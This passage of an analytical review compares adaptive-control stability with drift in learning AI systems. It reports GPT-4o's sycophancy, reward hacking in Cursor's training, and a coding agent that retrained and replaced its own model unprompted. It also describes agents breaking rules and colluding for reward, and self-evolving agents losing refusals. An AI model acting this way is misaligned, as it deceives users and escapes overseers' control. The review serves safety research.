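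GPT-4o is a harder case for Cursor's argument, because users in OpenAI's A/B tests liked the flawed model. A programmer can tell when code doesn't run, but a person told that a bad plan is brilliant may leave the conversation pleased. Sycophancy raises the approval that the company is measuring, so more feedback of the same kind would have strengthened the behaviour.

OpenAI recognised the problem within days of the full release, partly from user feedback. By then the model was in a product with 500 million weekly users, and people at OpenAI had to interpret the complaints and overrule the favourable numbers. At Cursor's fastest release rate, OpenAI could have released about nine more versions during the two days of monitoring, each trained on approval from people the previous version had flattered.

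Cursor's claim is therefore more convincing for coding than for personal advice, and even in coding it covers only faults that users notice soon. In March 2026, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a user might keep an edit with a security flaw for months and the edit would still count as a success.

Engineers can also catch cheating in simulations if they look at more than the score. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes exercises in which the model had to rebuild a feature removed from a program. In one, the model worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a programming interface. Cursor found both hacks with monitoring software that used AI agents, and no real users were involved.

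Some of these failures resemble ones from adaptive control. Anderson's controller could not detect an equal change in both of its estimates, just as Cursor's training data did not capture broken tool calls and OpenAI's release tests did not detect sycophancy. Feedback can also come at the wrong time. It came too late for the MIT rule when the plant lagged its model, and OpenAI's thumbs signal came too early to reflect an answer's longer-term effect. But the rewards at Cursor and OpenAI pushed the models towards the unwanted behaviour, whereas Anderson's estimates only wandered. Neither company reported oscillations like those that late corrections cause in a control loop, and OpenAI's failure involved only one update, so there was no series of corrections that could overshoot.

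### Feedback on longer tasks

Delay is becoming more important as coding agents take on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues expected agents to return to the user only every few hours or less often. Feedback would be rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging finished work. Cassano therefore expected that Cursor would have to lengthen its training cycle again.

A single judgement at the end of a long job also gives little information about which step went wrong. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls and gets one wrong may still finish the job, so the mistake hardly affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added training that targets individual mistakes. Engineers insert a short hint, such as a list of available tools, at the point of the mistake and record how it changes the model's probabilities for its next words. They then train the model to move towards those probabilities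 without the hint, for that turn only.

This method corrects the model at the point where it goes wrong, but someone must first decide what counts as a mistake. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how simulated training also depended on people noticing problems. Engineers watched for unwanted habits, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or using only the command line, and added rewards to discourage them.

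### Release tests and rollback as safeguards

Both companies tested each version before release and could return to an earlier one. These safeguards limit how long a bad update stays in use, provided someone recognises it as bad. Unlike a stability proof, they do not predict how the next update will behave.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was staff impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some updates before release, and announce even subtle changes. The sycophancy tests address a known fault, but giving more authority to staff who talk to the model is the broader remedy, because they noticed something that no test was measuring.

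Cursor's main test suite is CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from its own engineers' coding sessions. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. Cursor separately tests how the model handles ambiguous requests, user interruptions and questions it should answer without editing anything. A model that had stopped editing could still do well on those questions, so Cursor needs tests that require edits to detect too much caution.

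A test suite can also become less reliable when its contents enter the training data. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (July 2026) discloses that the model's training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's own code, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor has since removed that code from the training data for future models.

Frequent releases can also hide a gradual decline. At one release every five hours, Cursor could release about 34 versions in a week. If each were 0.1 per cent worse than the one before, a difference too small for the tests to detect, the model would be more than 3 per cent worse by the end of the week. Engineers who compared each version only with the previous one would miss the decline, much as a controller's visible error can stay small while its parameters drift. They could detect it by also comparing each new version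 with a fixed older one.

Rollback is easiest after a single large update. OpenAI knew which version to restore, although restoring it could not undo the effect of any advice people had already followed. With Composer's clarifying questions, the editing rate fell over a series of versions, so restoring the previous version would have changed little. An earlier version would have raised the rate only temporarily, because further training with the same reward would have lowered it again, so Cursor had to correct the reward.

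Cursor has since trained Grok 4.5 jointly with the AI developer SpaceXAI, on a dataset that included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of developers working with agents. This used past interactions to build a new model, rather than to update a released one every few hours. The company said it would also keep offering Composer 2.5. Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company in August 2026. On 30 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product was now called Grok Build.

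## Agents that change their own memory, tools and weights

At OpenAI and Cursor, staff chose the rewards, tested each new version and could withdraw it. Some AI agents go through a similar cycle by themselves, revising their notes, instructions, programs or weights between tasks. Since late 2025, several groups have tested whether such agents keep following the rules they started with.

### What changes and what limits it

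Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write the changeable parts of an agent as θ = (model, memory, tools, workflow), where the workflow is the sequence of steps the agent follows. After each task the agent updates them:

next θ = f(θ, τ, r)

Here τ is the record of what the agent did and r is the feedback it received. This has the form of an adaptation rule, but most of the parameters are text or code.

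| Mechanism | What plays the part of the parameter | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored experiences | Records of past tasks, or lessons drawn from them, which the agent reads before a new task | The space in the prompt, and the rule that selects which records to read |
| Rewritten instructions and workflow | The wording of the instructions and the order of the steps | The number of revisions tried, and the test that picks the best one |
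| Saved tools | Programs the agent has written or downloaded | Any checks before the agent saves or reuses a program |
| Further training on its own results | The weights | The learning rate and the number of training steps |

Only weight updates have a real counterpart to the adaptation gain, because a developer can make them as small as necessary by lowering the learning rate. A stored sentence is either in the prompt or not, and a single sentence can reverse a decision. Designers can make an agent revise its memory less often, but that does not make each revision smaller.

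Lin and colleagues, who want agents to test changes before keeping them, describe a gate for this purpose. If Δ is a proposed change, then

next state = current state + c·Δ

where c is 1 if the change passes automated tests or human review and 0 if it fails. The gate resembles projection, but the proof for projection requires a fixed allowed set that contains a working value. In Lin and colleagues' design the tests are themselves among the items the agent can edit, so the allowed set can move along with the agent. The design also logs every edit, which lets engineers find and reverse a bad one.

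An agent's ability to change itself also depends on whether it has access to its own weights. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security firm Irregular in September 2026, describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent doing routine software maintenance retrained and replaced the model that ran both the application and future copies of the agent. Nobody had told it to train or replace anything.

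### When breaking a rule pays

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents keep following a rule when breaking it brings a higher reward. Its 16 scenarios included a baker who may buy flour only from Store A although Store B is cheaper. The rules were morally neutral so that the results would reflect only self-interest. The study tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 64 prompts over six rounds. Each prompt listed the agent's earlier choices and their outcomes, and breaking the rule always brought the higher reward. The models' weights stayed fixed, so any change in behaviour came from the history in the prompt.

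The researchers also trained versions of each model to follow the rules, using 160 other prompts from the same scenarios. One method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The other, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each version broke the rule.

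| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 46.9 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-8B with DPO | 29.7 | 28.1 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-8B with GRPO | 23.4 | 40.6 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0 | 64.1 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with DPO | 18.8 | 35.9 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO | 7.8 | 15.6 | 20.3 |

Violations rose in every version. Even the most resistant, Llama with GRPO, went from 5 violations in 64 prompts to 13.

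Han and colleagues conclude that the trained models converge toward unaligned behaviour. They write that Llama lost nearly all the benefit of DPO, since its final rate of 45.3 per cent is close to the original model's starting rate of 50 per cent. But the original model had reached 73.4 per cent by then. When the models are compared in the same round, DPO's advantage shrank only from 31 points to 28, and GRPO's grew from 42 points to 53. For Qwen, DPO kept its advantage and GRPO lost about two fifths of its own. The training therefore mostly gave the agents a better starting point, but did not stop them from responding to the rewards.

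In four of the six versions, more than half of the total rise came between the first and second rounds, and the rates then climbed more slowly. This also doesn't fit the word "tipping", which suggests a sudden change after a long stable period. Six rounds are too few to tell whether the rates would have levelled off. Results for rules about where to buy flour also don't show how readily the same models would abandon a rule against serious harm.

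In a second test, Qwen3-8B solved easy arithmetic problems before attempting hard ones. It could spend three units to use a tool or one unit to reason without it. Over four rounds, with more easy problems each time, tool use fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent in the original model and to zero in the versions trained with DPO and GRPO. Accuracy on the hard problems fell from 33 to 21 per cent in the original, from 63 to 38 per cent with DPO and from 83 to 54 per cent with GRPO.

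Han and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy partly to the loss of the tool and partly to too much practice on easy problems. Losing the tool cannot explain much of the fall, because a model that used it on 8 per cent of problems could lose at most 8 points of accuracy by giving it up, and the GRPO version lost 29. The training had also failed in its purpose of making the models use the tool more than the original did.

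### Collusion among eight agents

Han and colleagues then set up a game in which violations could spread between agents. In each of three rounds, eight copies of Qwen3-8B decided whether to collude, then saw everyone's choices and the outcome. Collusion succeeded if at least t agents took part. In the standard version, success multiplied a colluder's capital by 1.2 and failure multiplied it by 0.8, while an agent that stayed out kept what it had.

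If p is the chance of success, colluding pays when

1.2p + 0.8(1 − p) > 1

which means that p must exceed one half. Suppose an agent expects each of the other seven to collude independently with the same probability. Colluding is then worthwhile once that probability passes a critical value:

| Colluders needed, t | Critical probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 6 | 64% |
| 8 | 91% |

Above the critical value, more agents have reason to join, which makes success even more likely, while below it colluders lose capital and drop out. The critical value is therefore an unstable equilibrium, like the one that retraining moves away from when predictions strongly influence outcomes.

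The results followed this pattern. With t = 4, the original model colluded in 76.8 per cent of first-round decisions, the DPO version in 57.1 per cent and the GRPO version in 35.7 per cent, which is almost exactly the critical value. Collusion generally increased over the three rounds when t was 2 or 4. When t was 6 or 8, early attempts failed and collusion declined, often to nearly zero. The agents stopped colluding because it lost them money, so this decline is not evidence that the alignment training worked.

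A single success had a large effect. In GRPO groups that colluded successfully in the first round with t = 4, every agent colluded in the second. But the sample is small. The percentages fit one run of each of Han and colleagues' seven game scenarios, or 56 decisions per round. If so, 35.7 per cent is 20 colluders, enough to reach the threshold of four in at most five groups.

### Unsafe changes without a reward for harm

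Han's agents broke rules because the experiment rewarded them for it. Shao and colleagues looked for harmful side effects of self-improvement on ordinary tasks. In one test, SE-Agent, a coding agent built on the large model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it for malicious code, first without the strategies in its prompt and then with them.

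In another test, a program called AFlow started with a one-step coding workflow, in which the model Qwen2.5-72B wrote an answer, and searched for a better workflow over 20 iterations. It scored each candidate on harmless programming exercises. The table compares how the starting and final workflows handled requests for malicious code.

| System | Result | Before | After | After a warning in the prompt |
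|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent (memory) | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| SE-Agent (memory) | Produced the harmful result | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow (workflow) | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow (workflow) | Produced the harmful result | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Judging by its figures, the memory-based agent neither refused nor successfully carried out about a quarter of requests. Its refusal rate therefore fell by more than its rate of causing harm rose.

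The winning workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers independently and had the model combine or choose among them. Shao and colleagues found that this last step favoured more detailed answers, so for a malicious request it could favour a working attack. Arithmetic supports their explanation. If one attempt ends in refusal 36.3 per cent of the time, and the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do, it should refuse 0.363³ of the time, or 4.8 per cent. The measured rate was 5.6 per cent. Attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so the close match is partly luck, but the result still shows that a workflow can become much less safe without any change in the model.

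Training on self-generated data had a slower effect. Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model invents coding tasks and then solves them, made every model that Shao and colleagues tested less safe. When they repeated the training on two models for 200 steps and measured safety every ten steps, it declined gradually, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A separate computer-operating agent, trained on tasks chosen to address its own failures, lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided. The researchers call this forgetting, the same problem that affects factory models trained on new data.

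Memory could also change behaviour abruptly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B saved its past conversations and the ratings it received. Its safety on ten test questions stayed steady for 50 rounds, then collapsed at round 60. The logs record that in between, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. The cause is unusually clear, but this is one scenario with few test questions, so it is weak evidence of when such a change would happen elsewhere.

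To test more models, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 sets of past experiences in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. In one, a medical agent had often reassured patients and suggested deep breathing. After reading those records, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave the same advice to someone who had been shot. Across seven models, an average of 71.8 per cent of answers were unsafe with such memories, compared with none without them. This figure measures how often models follow misleading records they are given, not how often they would build up such records themselves.

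Saved tools created a different weakness. For example, an agent wrote a program for the harmless task of unpacking an archive, and was then given a similar task in which the archive might contain a malicious file path. Eight leading models acted unsafely in 56 to 76 per cent of 25 such cases. These rates do not measure how much harm reuse caused, because a new program written for the second task might have had the same flaw.

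The researchers also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and let agents decide whether to turn the copies into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7 per cent of the time. When instructed to assess safety first, it refused 69 per cent of the time. Even with that instruction, a gate in which the agent reviews its own tools would have admitted almost a third of the malicious ones.

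Other countermeasures also recovered only part of the loss. Telling agents to treat memories as references and decide independently reduced unsafe answers in the hand-written cases from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's score from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, which was still below its original level.

### Conversations that settle

Some changes of this kind stop growing. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far models strayed from their instructions during a conversation and found that the distance levelled off. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user increasingly asked for a chatty style. In another, models played airline or shop customers with fixed goals. The conversations lasted about eight to ten turns.

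At each turn the researchers compared the test model's probabilities for its next words with those of a stronger model, GPT-4.1, which saw the same conversation and the original goal. The divergence D between them is zero when the probabilities are identical. They then fitted a line to its changes:

next D − D = a + b·D

If b is negative, D tends to fall when it is above −a/b and rise when it is below. The estimated b was negative for every model. In the customer task, reminding the models of their goal at the fourth and seventh turns reduced the average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent. The three models' scores from a separate AI judge rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4.

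There is good evidence that these conversations avoided runaway drift, but weaker evidence that anything pulled them back toward a balance point. In the fitted equation, each turn multiplies the distance from that point by 1 + b. For the larger Llama model without reminders, b was −1.05, which would mean an almost complete return in one turn. But random variation around a constant average also gives a b of about −1, because an unusually high reading is normally followed by a lower one. A slow trend beneath such variation would be hard to see in eight turns.

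For the smaller Llama model with reminders, b was −2.44. At that value, the distance from the balance point would change sign and grow by 44 per cent each turn, so the conversation would not settle there. Reminders lowered the estimated balance point for this model from 20.4 to 17.6, but slightly raised it for the larger one, from 14.8 to 15.7. The comparison with GPT-4.1 also does not detect any change that affects both models equally.

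The reminders work somewhat like leakage toward the original goal, which is a much better preset value than the zero used in the drift example. Dongre's models received no reward for departing from that goal, whereas each violation increased the reward for Han's agents. The two results are therefore compatible, because a conversation can settle when nothing consistently pushes it away from its instructions, while an agent can keep drifting if its rewards consistently push it away. Even an agent that settles could be unsafe, since it could settle at a high rate of violations.

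### Evidence about longer use

Forecasts for months of use are much less certain. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, projected that success on tasks would fall from 87.3 per cent in stable systems to 50.6 per cent in drifting ones, with detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, not from running agents, so they depend on the simulation's assumptions. So does the projected 81.5 per cent reduction in drift from combining three remedies. Rath also identified drifting systems with an index that includes how often people have to intervene, which partly guarantees the finding that these systems need more intervention. Han, Shao and Dongre also used artificial tasks, but they measured the responses of real models.

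Measurements over many sessions are scarce. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for threats that build up from one session to the next.

*Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) tests a measure that needs no correct answers or examples of healthy behaviour. It estimates how much each message helps to predict the reply, beyond what the previous message predicts. In conversations involving language models, replacing messages with ones from other turns lowered the measure by about 90 per cent, which suggests that it detects a real connection between message and reply. But the researchers could establish that connection for the model's side in only 25 of 58 conversations between a person and a model. None of the conversations contained a known fault,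 so the experiment did not test whether the measure warns of drift.

A controller's parameters drift gradually and unnoticed, because the tracking error stays small until a burst supplies the data that correct them. Self-training also eroded safety gradually, but the refund habit appeared within ten rounds, and most of Han's versions changed fastest after a single round. Ordinary performance could hide the changes in Shao's experiments, because the coding scores and customer ratings that guided them did not penalise a lost refusal or an unjustified refund. No experiment produced a burst that restored the original behaviour. Failed collusion came closest to correcting itself, because it cost the agents capital, whereas the service agent's refund earned a high rating, which reinforced the mistake.

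## Neural networks under long continued training

Shao and colleagues saw safety decline over 200 steps of self-training. Longer training can damage a network more generally, even when the data are harmless. The network may forget old tasks, and it may also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new ones. These failures can occur separately, since a network that forgets everything may still learn quickly.

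### Why new training overwrites old skills

A model with two weights can forget one task when it is trained on another. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the correct output is 2, which the model has learned to produce with weights (1, 1). In task B, the input is (1, 0) and the correct output is 3. Gradient descent on task B changes only w₁, because the input multiplies w₂ by zero. Training stops at weights (3, 1), which produce the correct output on task B but 4 instead of 2 on task A.

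The weights (3, −1) would have solved both tasks, so the model had enough capacity, but task B's data contain no information about w₂. An adaptive controller's parameters can drift for a similar reason, but noise and disturbances move them much more slowly than ordinary learning moves the weights here.

Language models can seem to lose whole skills this way. *EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Nemotron-1.5B, a small language model, that different projects had trained further on mathematics with reinforcement learning. The table gives their scores in per cent. The paper's own version, also called EntroPIC, was trained with a method that controls how varied the model's answers are during training.

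| Model | Mathematics | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Graduate science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.0 | 41.7 | 28.3 | 35.9 |
| QuestA | 63.7 | 30.0 | 0.00 | 13.1 |
| JustRL | 62.1 | 28.1 | 0.36 | 30.1 |
| EntroPIC | 65.4 | 48.2 | 40.9 | 38.9 |

The drop in scores may overstate how much knowledge the model lost. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. QuestA's 13.1 suggests that the model often failed to answer in the required form, and the same fault could explain part of the collapse in coding. The projects also differed in other parts of their training, so the comparison can't show that controlling variety protected the third model.

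### Networks that stop learning

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image-recognition networks on thousands of tasks in succession. In each task, the network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 training images. The tasks did not get harder, so a fall in accuracy on new ones would mean the network was learning less well. Accuracy reached 88 per cent on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, accuracy at every learning rate shown was close to or below that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

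In another experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, with five new kinds added at a time and the old images still available. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images. After 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower.

Performance can collapse even when the environment does not change. The researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning that developers also use on language models. With constant floor friction, performance improved for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every attempt. The data it learned from kept changing because its behaviour did, as in any closed loop.

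Most of the robot network's units had become dormant, meaning they almost never produced an output. A common type of unit outputs z when z is positive and zero otherwise. If z is negative for every input, small changes to the unit's weights don't affect the answer, so the gradient for those weights is zero and training cannot revive the unit.

This is a loss of excitation, but the cause is different from that in an adaptive controller. In Anderson's plant, the signals that multiply the unknown parameters became constant. In a network, a small change in a weight is multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight, which itself depends on the weights. A network can therefore lose excitation even if its data remain just as varied.

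Dohare and colleagues thought an equally systematic study of large language models would be too expensive. Yang and colleagues measured a narrower property, the entropy of a model's choices, which is high when many next words are plausible and zero when only one is possible. When they trained the language model Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, entropy dropped sharply after about 1,000 steps, and the model then improved more slowly.

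A model with two possible answers shows why low entropy slows learning. Let p be the probability of the first answer, z = ln(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds, and Δ the extra reward it earns. Gradient ascent on the average reward gives

dz/dt = p(1 − p)·Δ

At p = 0.999 the factor p(1 − p) is about 250 times smaller than at p = 0.5. If the second answer becomes the better one, the model will take a long time to switch, because it hardly ever tries that answer. This resembles loss of plasticity, but Yang's team did not test whether the model could still learn a new task.

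### Remedies as update rules

In the table, w stands for the weights, η for the learning rate and L for the loss on the current data.

| Remedy | Update | Control counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | w ← w − η(∇L + λw) | Leakage toward zero |
| Pull toward initial weights w₀ | w ← w − η(∇L + λ(w − w₀)) | Leakage toward a preset value |
| Penalty on changed outputs | w ← w − η(∇L + β∇D), where D is the divergence from the starting model's outputs | Leakage in behaviour |
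| Replay | w ← w − η(∇L + ∇L_old) | Excitation from stored data |
| Refreshed units | Occasionally give a little-used unit new random weights | Added excitation |
| Clipping | Ignore further gains once a choice's probability has changed by a set percentage | Limited adaptation speed |

For plain gradient descent, weight decay is exactly sigma-modification. With the optimiser Adam, the match is looser if the developer adds the penalty to the loss, because Adam rescales each weight's gradient, including the leak. In Dohare's two-object tasks, weight decay preserved plasticity for at least 5,000 tasks. It was not enough in the 100-object experiment, where the network that fell behind already used weight decay. It also had a drawback similar to sigma-modification's bias, since it made the walking robot's weights so small that the robot could not commit to good behaviour.

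Pulling the weights toward their initial values is exactly leakage toward a nonzero preset value. With λ = 1 and a squared loss of ½(error)², the two-weight model ends at (2, 1) instead of (3, 1), and is wrong by 1 on both tasks. How useful the preset value is depends on the network. A pretrained language model can already perform useful tasks with its initial weights, whereas a new network with random weights can't perform any task but can learn quickly.

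A penalty on changed outputs lets the weights move as long as the behaviour stays the same. If it covers task A's input, the two-weight model can reach (3, −1) and solve both tasks. For the model with two answers, the comparison with leakage is exact in the log-odds:

dz/dt = p(1 − p)·[Δ − β(z − z₀)]

where z₀ is the starting model's value. The pull balances the reward at z = z₀ + Δ/β. With Δ = 0.1 and β = 0.01, training can multiply the starting odds by about 22,000, so the penalty hardly restrains the final behaviour. With β = 0.2, it multiplies them by only 1.6.

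The comparison is less exact in a large network, because different answers depend on the same weights and the penalty covers only the inputs on which the developer computes it. A penalty computed on task B's input would hold back w₁ but would not adjust w₂ to protect task A. Likewise, a penalty computed on mathematics prompts does not directly protect a model's coding ability.

Replay adds old examples to the new ones. In the two-weight model, tasks A and B together determine both weights, and training finds (3, −1). Control engineers use the same remedy, called concurrent learning, in which a controller stores past measurements and keeps fitting them. The match is exact for a linear model whose true parameters stay constant. If those parameters change, old data pull the estimate toward outdated values.

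Refreshing units is only loosely similar to adding a test signal, because it varies the network instead of the input. Dohare and colleagues' version, continual backpropagation, scores each unit by the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent inputs. In the 100-object experiment, it replaced about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates. Each new unit started with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so it did not affect the network's answers at first. The method eliminated the loss of plasticity in that experiment. On the robot, the researchers had to add slight weight decay to make it reliable.

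Clipping limits how much one batch of data can change the model. With the common limit of 20 per cent, a good choice whose probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.12 stops contributing to the gradient. Other examples can still raise its probability, and ten successive increases of 20 per cent would bring it to 0.62. Clipping therefore slows change but doesn't limit the total change over many batches. It also ignores how quickly users respond, which time-scale separation would have to take into account. Clipping is standard in PPO, and it did not prevent the walking robot's failure.

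### When old data become a burden

Even unlimited replay can be the wrong choice. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) compared a learner that replays all past data with one that restarts at each new task and trains only on that task. Both made the same number of updates with the same batch size. They were scored only on their performance on the current task, averaged over the learner's lifetime.

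| Data | Full replay | Restart |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of ten kinds of object, changing gradually from 2004 to 2014 | 0.681 | 0.465 |
| Five unrelated image datasets | 0.430 | 0.470 |
| Ten robot-manipulation tasks | 0.274 | 0.514 |

Replay usually gives a better start, but its final solution is a compromise between tasks. Let E_restart and E_replay be the excess error that each learner accumulates before it settles, and let I be the amount by which replay's settled error exceeds the restarting learner's. If I is positive, replay does worse on tasks longer than

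N = (E_restart − E_replay)/I

For example, if these errors are 600 and 100 and I is 0.05, restarting wins on tasks of more than 10,000 steps.

The compromise gets worse if the tasks keep drifting in one direction. Suppose the best value of a parameter rises by 1 with each task. After 21 equally long tasks, a learner that fits all the data equally well is 10 below the current best value, while one that fits only the last three tasks is 1 below it. Lanzillota and colleagues prove that, for quadratic losses, the quantity I grows with the square of the number of tasks under steady drift, grows in proportion to that number if the tasks follow a random walk, and does not grow if the tasks stay within a bounded region. They also report that a method between full replay and restarting outperformed both under controlled drift.

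Engineers face the same choice when they decide how fast an estimator should discount old measurements, with full replay corresponding to no discounting. The comparison applies only where past tasks matter solely as a guide to the present. But a coding assistant's users may return to an old programming language at any time, and a score based on the current task would not reflect any decline in the assistant's ability with that language until they did.

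### Controllers that adjust the training

Each remedy has a strength that the developer must choose, and a feedback controller can adjust it during training. EntroPIC does this for entropy. Training on successful answers lowers entropy and training on failures raises it, so Yang and colleagues multiply the weight of successes by 1 + α and of failures by 1 − α, where

α = Kp·e + Ki·S

Here e is the current entropy minus its target, and S is the sum of past errors. This is proportional-integral control, which the cruise control also used. In practice, it applies only to words that the model gave a probability above 95 per cent.

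If C is the amount by which one unit of α lowers entropy in a single step, their analysis gives

next e = e − C(Kp·e + Ki·S) + D

where D is any constant push on entropy from the rest of training. Without the integral term, the error settles at D/(C·Kp). With it, S grows until it cancels D, and the error goes to zero. A sufficient condition for stability is

(1 − C·Kp)² < 1 − C·Ki

With the gains they used, Kp = 1 and Ki = 0.01, C must be less than 1.99. Since C grows with the learning rate, too high a rate would make the corrections overshoot. The proof treats C as constant, but C also depends on the model's probabilities, which change during training.

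Over 2,000 steps, EntroPIC kept entropy near its target and raised average accuracy on mathematics to 58.7 per cent, compared with 55.2 for GRPO and 56.9 for the next best entropy method. When training used each batch for several updates, so that some answers came from a slightly older version of the model, GRPO scored 49.3, proportional control 52.2 and proportional-integral control 54.7.

The published code limits α to between −1 and 1 but keeps adding to S while α is at the limit. Control engineers call this integral windup. After a long period at the limit, the controller would keep pushing the entropy in the same direction even after it had passed its target. Dydek's X-15 controller avoided a similar problem by ignoring errors caused by saturation.

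Entropy does not show whether a model is exploiting its reward. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a preference model that scores answers on three learned axes, which roughly contrast helpfulness with verbosity, accuracy with fluency, and safety with directness. Their controller measures each axis's share of the variation between answers. If aₗ is the share of axis l and aₗ⁰ its initial value, drift is

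D = Σ aₗ·ln(aₗ/aₗ⁰)

While D exceeds 0.2, the controller lowers the weight of axes whose share has grown, raises the weight of the others, and multiplies the penalty for departing from the starting model by 1.5 at each step. If equal shares become 70, 15 and 15 per cent, D is 0.28, and the first correction changes the weights from 1 each to about 0.56, 1.22 and 1.22. The penalty can rise from 0.01 to its ceiling of 0.2 in eight steps, but takes about 300 steps to fall back.

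The researchers trained for five epochs, or passes through the data, with preference models of 2 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of comparisons, adjusted for length, in which GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, preferred the trained model's answer to its own.

| Preference model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Off | 45.4 | 48.6 | 47.1 | 43.9 | 39.3 |
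| 2 billion | On | 45.6 | 48.9 | 51.1 | 50.8 | 50.2 |
| 8 billion | Off | 49.7 | 55.9 | 52.8 | 51.5 | 47.8 |
| 8 billion | On | 49.8 | 54.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

By the fifth epoch, runs with the controller scored about 9 to 11 points higher than runs without it. The runs without it kept the penalty fixed at the same initial value, 0.01, and this weak penalty did not prevent the decline. The third-epoch result is harder to explain. Without the controller, drift at the end of that epoch was 0.18 with the smaller preference model and 0.11 with the larger, both below the threshold at which the controller acts. Drift may have been higher earlier, or the runs may have differed by chance.

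The threshold works like a dead zone, and its width affected the results. With the larger preference model, a threshold of 0.05 gave 52.4 per cent after three epochs, about the same as no controller, because the controller also resisted useful changes. Umer and colleagues do not prove convergence, and they warn that badly chosen settings could make the drift oscillate. The controller also cannot detect a fault that the preference model doesn't represent.

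Both controllers work during training, when a developer can still inspect the result before release. *Biologically Inspired Coordination of Parameter Selection and Update Strength* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes SyCo, a system that controls the updates a language model makes during use, without correct answers to learn from. SyCo checks whether the model's entropy is falling, whether the probability of its answers is rising, and whether its repeated answers to the same question are becoming more consistent. It counts each of these signals only if the signal improved in at least 40 of the last 50 steps.

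| Signals that are improving | Learning rate relative to its base value |
|---|---|
| Entropy and probability | 1.3 |
| Agreement, and either entropy or probability but not both | 0.7 |
| Any other combination | 0.1 |

Average accuracy on ten new tasks was 78.0 per cent, compared with 76.1 at a fixed learning rate. Without the 50-step smoothing, the method reacted to every fluctuation and accuracy was 75.7 per cent, slightly worse than at the fixed rate.

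An adaptive controller's error comes from measuring the plant, but all three of SyCo's signals come from the model's own predictions. A model that grows steadily more confident in a wrong answer can therefore meet the condition for the largest updates. When the model gave wrong answers with at least 90 per cent confidence, SyCo made the updates smaller but did not stop them. Its average multiplier was 0.24, compared with 0.57 for a controller that used confidence alone.

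SyCo also limits the damage by replaying fewer than 100 labelled examples from earlier tasks and training only a tenth of the components in a small set of added weights. Without the restriction on components, accuracy on altered data from the earlier tasks first rose and then declined as adaptation continued. Zhang and colleagues tested adaptation from a stored starting model but did not test how well SyCo retains what it learned over a succession of tasks, so their results do not show how much it would forget in months of use.

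## Which stability guarantees carry over to learning AI systems

An adaptive controller can come with a proof that its loop stays bounded, but the proof depends on assumptions, few of which hold for a language-model agent. EntroPIC, SyCo and similar systems for steering a network's training rely mostly on tuning and tests instead.

### What the classical proof needs

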